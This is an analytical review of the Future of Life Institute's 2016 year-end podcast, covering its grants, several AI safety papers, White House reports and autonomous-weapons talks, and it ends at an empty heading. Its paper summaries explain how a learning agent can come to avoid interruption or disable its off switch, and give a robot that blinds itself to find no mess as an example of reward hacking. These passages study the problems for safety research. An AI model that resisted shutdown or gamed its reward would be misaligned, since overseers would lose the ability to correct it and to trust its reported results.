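# The Future of Life Institute's 2016 year-in-review podcast

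## The episode, its speakers and the institute behind it

On 30 December 2016 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published *FLI 2016*, a podcast episode in which eight of its founders, staff and volunteers looked back on the year. They named what had pleased them most and what they hoped for in 2017. They talked mainly about AI safety (research on making AI systems behave as intended and on preventing serious harm from them) and less about nuclear weapons.

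Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, recalls in the episode that a couple of years earlier AI safety had consisted of "tiny communities" that hardly talked to each other and had no money for research. FLI had since funded some of the work he praises, so the speakers are often judging the results of their own efforts.

### FLI at the end of 2016

FLI was not yet three years old. Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in Boston, who goes by Victoria in the episode; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn is the only founder who does not appear in the episode. He had also helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation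 has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) records FLI's public launch in May 2014, where Tallinn spoke.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, 2017), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, gives the fullest account of how the five came together. According to CFAR, Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn had worked together on a conference in 2011. Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013, and that autumn they got to know a circle of Boston rationality enthusiasts, some of whom, including Krakovna, shared a house called Citadel. Volunteers, many of them from that circle, then did much of the work to launch FLI and plan a large conference. CFAR wrote this history to demonstrate its own influence, so its guesses about what would have happened without CFAR deserve less trust than the names and dates, which are probably accurate.

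The conference, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. It brought together leading AI researchers from universities and companies and the much smaller number of people who worked on safety. Elon Musk afterwards promised $10 million for AI safety research, and FLI used part of it for the 2015 grants, which totaled about $7 million and went to 37 teams. An open letter from the conference called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" and had more than 8,000 signatures by the time CFAR wrote. FLI published a second open letter in 2015, on autonomous weapons.

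According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*, unpaid directors and volunteers handled most of the leadership and administration, and a very small group of full-time employees ran outreach and other projects. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* list all five founders as unpaid officers or directors. They also show that FLI took in $201,329 in 2014, about $2.1 million in 2015 and $3.29 million in 2016, and that it spent $2.71 million in 2016.

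FLI's own figure for 2016 spending is slightly lower, at $2.6 million. It spent 84 percent of that, or roughly $2.2 million, on AI research, mostly as first instalments to the 37 teams. Outreach took 7 percent and AI conferences 6 percent. Nuclear safety projects and project support have the smallest shares in FLI's chart, one at 1 percent and the other at 2 percent, so nuclear projects cost at most about $52,000. That is surprisingly little, given that FLI's communications director speaks on the podcast of "incredible headway with our nuclear weapons efforts". Some nuclear work was probably counted as outreach, since several of FLI's most popular web pages concerned nuclear weapons. Even so, judging by its spending, FLI was mainly a funder of AI research, with a small publicity operation.

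### How Conn made the episode

Ariel Conn, the communications director, made the episode by interviewing her colleagues over about two weeks and joining their answers with her own narration. The speakers therefore never respond to one another, and Conn never presses anyone on an answer. FLI had started its monthly podcast only that autumn.

She interviewed seven people. Four were founders of FLI: Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna and Tegmark, who was also its president. Richard Mallah directed FLI's AI projects. Lucas Perry was a project coordinator and had helped lead the nuclear campaign. David Stanley, a postdoctoral researcher in computational neuroscience at Boston University, coordinated the volunteers.

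Krakovna was changing jobs when the episode came out. That month, the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that does mathematical work on AI safety, reported that she and the researcher Jan Leike were joining the safety team at Google DeepMind, the London-based AI company (MIRI, December 2016). In the episode, she praises a DeepMind paper and is pleased that FLI's grants contributed to the year's results. She has ties to both organizations.

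### Tegmark's race

Tegmark speaks first. He describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and he thinks the future could be wonderful if wisdom wins.

Tegmark says that every way in which 2016 is better than the Stone Age is due to technology, so he does not want to give it up. But powerful technology can also do great harm, and people need to understand how to manage it before the harm gets out of control. In the past, they managed this by learning from mistakes. They invented fire, "messed up a bunch of times", and then invented the fire extinguisher. Tegmark calls this strategy "a terrible idea" for nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and anything that can alter the climate. He does not say why, but the reason must be that one mistake could be too large to recover from, so people have to plan ahead.

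He then cites three events of 2016 as signs that they had begun to do so. World leaders signed the Paris climate agreement. The United Nations voted to start negotiations about nuclear weapons, and it also took up the issue of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

The argument's first premise is too strong, since laws and political institutions also separate 2016 from the Stone Age, but the argument depends little on it. It depends mainly on the step that Tegmark leaves unstated. That step is most convincing for a full-scale nuclear war. It is less convincing for climate change, where the damage builds up over decades and governments can correct their policies as they go, though they cannot undo all of it. Even nuclear weapons have left some room for learning, because people can study near misses. Tegmark himself says later in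 the episode that war between the United States and Russia "has almost happened many, many times", and FLI maintained a public timeline of these close calls. Tegmark needs only the narrower claim that people cannot rely on learning from the catastrophe itself.

Planning ahead also requires some idea of what will go wrong. Later in the episode, however, Krakovna implies that the right plan is not yet known. She favours a "portfolio approach" to AI safety, in which many teams start from different assumptions in the hope that some of them prove correct.

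Tegmark's three examples of wisdom catching up with technology are an agreement and two decisions to talk. They do show that governments were willing to consider these dangers in advance. But they don't establish that wisdom was catching up, because Tegmark offers no measure of how fast the technology was advancing in the meantime.

### From AI safety to existential hope

Conn then turns to AI safety. Aguirre describes a research community so large that he can no longer keep track of it. Mallah is pleased by publications from DeepMind and Google Brain and by governments' interest. Krakovna is pleased by safety workshops at major machine learning conferences and by several new papers.

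Chita-Tegmark broadens the discussion to how technology affects people. She asks how ready people are for it and whether psychological biases impair their judgement about what they are building. Later she recalls a conference at New York University where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether human-level AI would make people happy, and the audience fell silent.

Perry's highlight is the decision by Cambridge, Massachusetts, to divest from companies that make nuclear weapons. Stanley's is the response from volunteers abroad. The volunteers he oversaw worked more than 300 hours that year, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) annual report. He also helped get nine of FLI's most popular pages translated into eight languages.

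In the second half of the episode, the speakers look ahead. Tegmark says FLI will concentrate on AI and on the risk of accidental nuclear war, starting with an international AI conference. Aguirre wants better forecasts of when human-level AI might arrive, because the timing affects how to divide effort among AI, nuclear weapons, global warming and biotechnology. Mallah wants more work on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Chita-Tegmark again focuses on people, asking what will happen to their privacy, to their well-being if AI displaces their jobs, and to the elderly or poor who may not keep up. Tegmark then names accidental nuclear war as the greatest threat of the coming year.

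Near the end, the speakers turn from dangers to hopes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. FLI uses "existential hope" for the opposite, the very good futures that technology could make possible. Mallah wants to encourage people to imagine such futures and work out where the paths to them diverge from the paths to disaster. Perry wants to produce more material on the subject, given the political climate.

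Conn ends her part by listing 25 groups she had enjoyed working with. They include AI safety organisations, academic societies, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was one of FLI's funders. About seven of the 25 work largely on nuclear weapons or peace, a much larger share than nuclear projects had in FLI's budget. Tegmark ends the episode by saying that life could have billions of years ahead of it, on Earth and far beyond, and that people should not lose sight of this because of the next election. This is also why FLI cares so much about extinction, which would forfeit that entire future.

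### A review made of highlights

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two companions to the episode. The first, a New Year web post titled "2016 Was More Successful Than Many Realize", collected FLI's most popular apps and articles and the events its members had attended. The post lists AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology as the risks FLI looks at most closely, but the episode discusses only AI and nuclear weapons at length. The second, the 2016 annual report, adds FLI's accounts and a long list of papers by grant recipients.

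The written versions are sometimes more exact. On the podcast, Tegmark says that the United Nations had decided to "start negotiations on the possibility of banning" lethal autonomous weapons. In the web post, the decision is to start discussions, and in the annual report it is to set up a group of governmental experts that would meet in 2017 and report back. That is well short of a negotiation, so the episode alone would have given listeners too strong an impression.

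This looseness fits the kind of document it is. According to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016*, the eight speakers discuss the developments they "were most excited about", which invites good news. They voice some dissatisfaction. Mallah says that safety research needs more funding, Stanley says that the media neglect these risks, and Aguirre says that he will "reserve judgement" about his optimism. But these remarks are about the world, and nobody mentions anything that FLI tried and failed to do or a target that it missed.

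At least one of FLI's plans for 2016 was delayed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*, the public record of a $100,000 grant, lists a second AI safety conference among FLI's plans for that year. FLI held it in January 2017, and the podcast's speakers mention it only as the first event of the new year. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters in itself, and about 160 people came, twice as many as in Puerto Rico. Still, the speakers could have compared the year with FLI's written plans and did not.

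Other organisations in the field also reviewed 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, went through its work area by area in its *Annual Review 2016*. The review reported £1.4 million in new pledged funding and listed the staff who had joined and left. It is more systematic than the podcast, but it mentions no failures either.

In its *2016 in review* (2017), by contrast, MIRI graded its progress in each research area against the grade it had predicted. In "error tolerance", for example, it had expected modest progress and judged the result limited. It listed the time its researchers had spent writing up papers among its main errors of the year, and it reported that its autumn fundraiser had brought in $595,947 against an initial target of $750,000. It also reported that Open Philanthropy's reviews of its work had been "generally quite critical". MIRI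 was a small nonprofit in the same field with some of the same donors, so FLI could also have published its disappointments but chose a format that left them out.

The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017) covered only highlights and hopes, and its *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, two years later, again covered accomplishments and hope. For its review of 2020, FLI added a question about the year's biggest lessons, and the tone changed. Most of the answers in *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021) concern the pandemic and the governments that mishandled it, so the episode was still not a review of FLI's own mistakes. But Tucker Davey, a team member, said that much of the progress in AI safety "may be false progress" because technology companies were using talk of ethics as cover. Tegmark,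 who four years earlier had seen people starting to win the race, now thought they were "backsliding".

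## The AI safety grants and the research they paid for

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Aguirre says that FLI's grants were small next to total spending on AI research but made "an enormous impact" because AI safety had been so short of money and talent. Krakovna gives examples, naming three excellent papers from 2016, and is excited that "our grant program contributed to these results". Whether the impact was enormous depends on how good such papers were and how many of them would have appeared without FLI.

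### How FLI gave the money away

Musk promised his $10 million in January 2015, and FLI asked for proposals the same month. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million to researchers at universities and other nonprofits for projects of up to three years. Most applicants could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a research centre on AI policy for up to $1.5 million. Projects had to aim to make AI more robust or more beneficial, rather than more capable.

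FLI also wanted to fund work that nobody else would. According to the call, a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the US National Science Foundation or a company's research budget. If the reviewers had applied that rule perfectly, every grant would have funded research that would not otherwise have been done, and Aguirre's claim would be easy to defend.

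The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy. Other winners planned to make robots explain their decisions or study who is liable when an autonomous system does harm.

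The last $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff had read the first-round proposals and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Musk's donation had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, so projects that lasted only one or two years would have left some of it unspent. Open Philanthropy solved this problem because it could pay for short projects and its staff got many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

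FLI rushed the competition, which caused problems. It advised finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to keep budgets low might have driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and might partly explain why rather few of the winners worked on deep learning. In hindsight that is a serious gap, since today's leading AI systems all rely on deep learning.

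By the end of 2016 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Future of Life Institute's annual report. That count may be slightly too high, because the report's list of 2016 publications has about forty entries, including a technical report, a working paper and some preprints. All three papers that Krakovna praises are on the list.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

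The first of the three, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), came from the Berkeley laboratory of Stuart Russell, one of the grantees. It is about how a robot could learn what a person wants.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. People have to specify the reward, and they often specify the wrong one. A vacuum robot that earns reward for picking up dirt may dump the dirt out and pick it up again. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person, assumes that the person is acting well, and works out which reward would explain the behaviour.

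Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with this. A robot that adopted a person's reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should get coffee for the person. A person who only makes coffee efficiently is also a poor teacher, because the robot never learns where the spare supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

They therefore defined a game for two players, a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities with which actions lead to new states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It also has a reward function with an unknown parameter, θ. θ is chosen at random at the start, and only the human sees it, though both players know the probability of each value. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same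 reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions. Because they share this reward, the robot does best to find out what the human values and the human does best to teach it, so nobody has to program either aim separately.

In the paper's own example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot at first considers every value of θ equally likely. The human moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

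Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects such a human concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are equally good and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice.

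Making one of each to teach the robot yields a total of 51 whatever θ is, while making staples throughout yields 92(1 − θ). Teaching is therefore better than making only staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446), and by symmetry it remains the best choice until θ reaches 51/92 (about 0.554). Outside that range, the human should make two of the preferred item. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human always does so, which is wrong within the range.

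Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a grid, where a simulated human steered a robot and the robot inferred which squares were valuable. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that headed straight for the highest reward. The test did not involve real people, who may teach badly. The method for computing the best pair of strategies also assumes that somebody can program both the human and the robot, which the researchers concede is "clearly infeasible in reality".

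A robot may therefore misjudge how the person is behaving. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in every game with shared payoffs, a robot that takes actions at face value, paired with a human who teaches, does better than a robot that expects teaching, paired with a human who does not teach. In the office example, for instance, the robot does not recognize that the human is teaching it but still makes the right choice. A designer who is unsure whether people will teach the robot thus has some reason to build one that takes their actions at face value.

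Developers of today's language models also try to learn what people want, usually from people's ratings of the models' answers, but they do not solve games of this kind. The 2016 paper's idea of a machine that starts out unsure of its purpose has lasted better as a way of thinking about the problem than as a training method. The researchers thank five funders, including FLI.

### Safely interruptible agents

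Even a robot with a clear goal can learn the wrong behavior from being shut down. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting them, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors. Another agent might learn to disable its off switch.

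They make the point precise with an agent that moves between two places, where each step of delay halves the value of a reward. In the first place, the agent can stay put and collect 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8. It can instead take an action that earns 1 at every step, which is worth 2 without interruptions. But this action leads through the second place, where a person may interrupt the agent, making it lose that step's reward. If interruptions come at least half the time, this option is worth at most 1.75: 1 for the first step, 0.25 for the next and 0.5 for everything after. An agent that maximises its reward then stays in the first place, where it is never interrupted.

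Whether a learning agent falls into this trap depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), for taking action a in state s. After each step both move the relevant entry towards a target, in which r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and the primes mark the next step:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all the actions available next
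- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the table already holds the correct values. In the second place, the agent's preferred action is worth 2, and the action that an interruption forces on it is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning uses only the best action, so its value for the trip is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not anyone interrupts. Sarsa uses the forced action when there is an interruption, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's average value for the trip is 1.75, which is lower than the 1.8 for staying put.

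Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing only the update, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if it were never interrupted again. The probability that an interruption takes effect has to start below 1 and rise towards 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same spot never explores beyond it. The proofs cover Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa in finite environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. A weaker result covers an idealised agent that no computer could run.

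This removes a bias, but it gives the agent no reason to protect its off switch. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted loses nothing by breaking the switch while pursuing another goal. It also takes no precautions before an interruption, so Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, need a completely different solution. They also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily have the same property. That question matters more now than in 2016, because developers mostly use such methods for reinforcement learning on language models.

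FLI's connection to the paper is loose. FLI's annual report lists it under Bostrom's grant, but Orseau and Armstrong do not mention FLI in their acknowledgements. They thank Alexander Tamas, an FLI donor, and colleagues at three institutions.

### Logical induction

The third paper, *Logical Induction*, is the most abstract. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), all at MIRI, asked how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Mathematicians do this informally. The paper's first example is the Riemann hypothesis, for which mathematicians had a good deal of evidence in 2016 but no proof.

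Standard probability theory doesn't allow such doubt. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In logic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2, but real reasoners, human or artificial, have limited time to think.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a slow proof process settles a few more statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders who have seen the past prices place their orders. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible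 profits grow without limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

Some digits of π are so far along that no quick method predicts them. If the reasoner always priced the statement that such a digit is a 7 at 50 cents, a trader could sell one share, wait until somebody computes the digit, and then sell a share on the next one. It would collect 50 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents a share. With only one share outstanding at a time, its risk would stay small while its profits grew forever. The criterion forbids this, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

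The researchers proved that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion, and that meeting it guarantees many other properties of good reasoning. For example, the prices become logically consistent in the limit, and the reasoner learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. The proof requires traders' orders to change smoothly with the price. Otherwise, a statement that is true only if its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because traders would buy it at any price under 50 cents and sell it at any other.

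The work matters for AI safety because an AI system might one day design a more capable successor. It could not work through all of the successor's reasoning in advance, so it would need sensible probabilities for the results of computations it had not run. Krakovna calls the paper "an impressive breakthrough", and as mathematics it deserves the praise. The Future of Life Institute went further in its annual report, predicting that the work could "revolutionize" fields such as economics and game theory. The researchers called their algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it wastes computing power and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, still presents it as a partial solution. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, but through a different method, the training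 of large models.

### A fourth paper, which FLI did not fund

Krakovna also praises the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), but she does not credit it to the grants, and it is not on FLI's list. *Concrete Problems* sets out five problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI.

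"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). Developers still struggle with reward hacking in 2026.

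Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", held FLI grants for other work. The paper is still better evidence that AI safety research was spreading to company laboratories than that FLI's money had produced results.

### How much difference the grants made

The most detailed appraisal, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, is far from independent. Open Philanthropy had paid for about a sixth of the grants. Daniel Dewey, whose judgements fill much of the update, had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, first author on *Concrete Problems*, advised Open Philanthropy and sat on FLI's review panel. FLI's staff also read the update before publication. These ties gave the people involved reasons to be kind, so their doubts deserve more weight than their praise.

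The update sorts many of the 37 projects into groups:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have paid for them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 8 | Run by people or groups in the effective altruism community, and somewhat likely to have happened in similar form anyway |
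| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, some of which would probably have happened anyway |
| 2 | Grants to CFAR and its summer school, probably valuable |

At least eight projects get no verdict. Dewey had low confidence in several of these judgements, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

The nine promising projects support Aguirre best, since they are good and unlikely to have happened otherwise. Krakovna's three papers are weaker support. The first had four other funders. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute already existed to do this sort of work, and researchers there had published on the off-switch problem in 2015, so they would probably have written something like the second and third papers without FLI, though perhaps more slowly.

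About eight of the funded projects had ranked below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a respectable record for the lowest-ranked winners, and it suggests that FLI still had useful projects to fund. But it is only a rough test of what Open Philanthropy's contribution added, because FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by trimming other grants, and first-year reports cannot show whether the work made AI safer.

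The small budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. It had less reason to be surprised than it suggests, since its own 2015 account says finalists were advised to ask for less than $100,000. FLI chose to fund many small projects, but a professor who can't hire anyone to start a new line of research may be tempted to spend the money on an existing one.

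Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about proposals that addressed AI safety in name, from researchers who then carried on with what they would have done anyway. It named nobody, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which projects these were. Stefano Ermon, for instance, won a grant to develop probabilistic reasoning with guaranteed accuracy, on the grounds that existing methods could not rule out catastrophic failures in systems such as self-driving cars. His team's 2016 papers included one on the Fourier analysis of hash functions, which fits the proposal but could also have been written by a group with no interest in safety.

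Aguirre is right that the field was short of money. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and the original $6 million would not have covered all the promising proposals. His word "enormous" is harder to justify, at least for research results by the end of 2016. The grants more plausibly mattered because they drew academics from neighbouring fields into AI safety and made the subject more respectable. Open Philanthropy also believed in this effect but was unsure how large it was.

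A grants programme can also prove worthwhile because of a single recipient. Christiano had proposed to study AI systems that do what a human operator would have done if consulted, including on tasks too complex for the operator to judge unaided. He later became a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, which is now a standard part of building language models. How much his FLI grant contributed to that work is unknown.

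FLI planned from the start to hold back about $4 million of the Musk programme for whichever areas proved most promising. In 2021 it announced a $25 million programme for reducing existential risk, more than three times the size of its first round of grants in 2015.

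## Winning over AI researchers and governments

Several speakers on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast say AI safety was becoming a normal part of AI research. Mallah is most excited by its "continued mainstreaming", Krakovna hopes it will become "even more mainstream", and Stanley thinks FLI helped to "legitimize the field". They are right that AI researchers were taking up safety work, but far fewer researchers shared FLI's worry about machines much more intelligent than people. The speakers don't distinguish between doing safety work and sharing that worry.

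### Workshops, companies and conferences

Krakovna's main example is Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a 2016 workshop at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had organised its Puerto Rico conference itself, but mainstream AI researchers helped run this workshop at one of their own conferences. FLI's annual report also lists a workshop on interpretable machine learning at NIPS, another large conference. But FLI co-organised and sponsored both, and its grants had paid for 15 workshops since 2015. The workshops show that large conferences were willing to host sessions on AI safety, but not how many researchers would have asked for them without FLI.

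Mallah points to more independent evidence, namely papers from DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, three organizations that could have spent the time on other work. Aguirre mentions the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook and other large companies had just founded to discuss good practice. He doesn't count it as a success yet, and wonders whether the new groups will agree on a direction or end up "doing their own thing".

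Interest was often at an early stage. Krakovna helped to moderate the safety session at a conference OpenAI held that year, where participants set the programme. The session turned into "a broad introductory Q&A", she wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Was More Successful Than Many Realize* (2016).

Chita-Tegmark's examples are two conferences at New York University. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, hosted the first, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company. The philosopher David Chalmers organised the second, on the ethics of AI, with 26 speakers over two days. Tegmark spoke at both. Although LeCun gave FLI a platform, he remained sceptical of its views and in 2023 publicly opposed its call for a pause in AI development.

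The replies to a White House request for public views on AI in June 2016 are a better test of opinion. There were 161, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts those that concern safety. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field, called research on safer AI urgent and wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It also said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery thought that superhuman AI was decades away and might never come.

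The companies' researchers were friendlier than the scholarly societies. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for work on aligning AI systems with their users' values, and Alex Kozak of X, Google's experimental laboratory, endorsed the agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI chose these excerpts and would have welcomed support for its own concerns, so its selection probably doesn't explain the societies' scepticism. In 2016, a researcher could work on reward hacking or safe exploration without embarrassment, but the field's own societies still wanted to play down superintelligence.

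### What the White House advised

Mallah says that governments had also realised that AI safety was important. He acknowledges that the White House reports of October 2016 focus on near-term safety, but says they treat longer-term concerns such as superintelligence as "not necessarily unreasonable for later this century". He adds that the reports support funding "right now" for safety work that can scale to future systems.

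The main report is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away. In a cover letter, two senior White House officials called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

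The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The council allowed that prudence required "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, which is presumably what Mallah had in mind. But he left out its conclusion, so a listener would have thought the White House was more worried than it was.

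He is on firmer ground about research. A companion document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, has a short passage on long-term safety and value alignment. It calls for research on four things:

- systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods for inferring what users value
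- values that provably survive when a system modifies its own software

That list is close to what MIRI and several FLI grantees were already studying, and the plan cites both FLI's first open letter and *Concrete Problems*. The list sets priorities but does not allocate funding.

MIRI called the main report "very promising". Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the council's comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

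The council's argument is reasonable if superintelligence is far away. Research and better security are useful in either case and cost little. But if the danger were only a few years off, a government might want to limit the training of the most powerful systems, which nobody would do to solve the privacy problems of 2016. In that case, the right policy does depend on whether the fears are justified.

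Mallah also says that Britain, Japan and Germany made "very positive statements" about AI safety. He names no documents, so this part of his claim is hard to check.

### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

Tegmark's claim about negotiations on autonomous weapons was less accurate. Governments had agreed only to set up a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

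Mallah had represented FLI in a project on the ethics of autonomous systems at the IEEE, an engineers' association. He says that the UN took the project's report "pretty seriously" and that it "may have influenced" the decision. Such influence is unlikely, because the IEEE published the report on 13 December 2016, three days before the CCW conference ended, and government experts had already recommended considering such a group that April. FLI also gave some credit to its own 2015 open letter. That letter had at least circulated for more than a year, but FLI offered no evidence of how much it mattered.

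In 2017 FLI campaigned on the issue by supporting an open letter to the CCW from more than 130 leaders of AI companies in 26 countries, according to its *2017 Annual Report*. FLI and Stuart Russell also made *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film about cheap killer drones, which Russell showed at a CCW side event that November. People watched the film around 60 million times.

The American government had little reason to accept a ban on autonomous weapons, however much publicity the issue received, because it saw benefits in them. The National Science and Technology Council had already written in 2016 that autonomy in American weapons allowed greater precision and "safer, more humane military operations", though it saw risks in moving away from direct human control.

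The talks faced their most important test at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood, and that night it was reduced to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.

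At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By half past three, both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal force. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The talks will continue for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

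Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement". He had announced negotiations in 2016, and ten years later Russia would not accept even the word.

### Asilomar and the other plans for 2017

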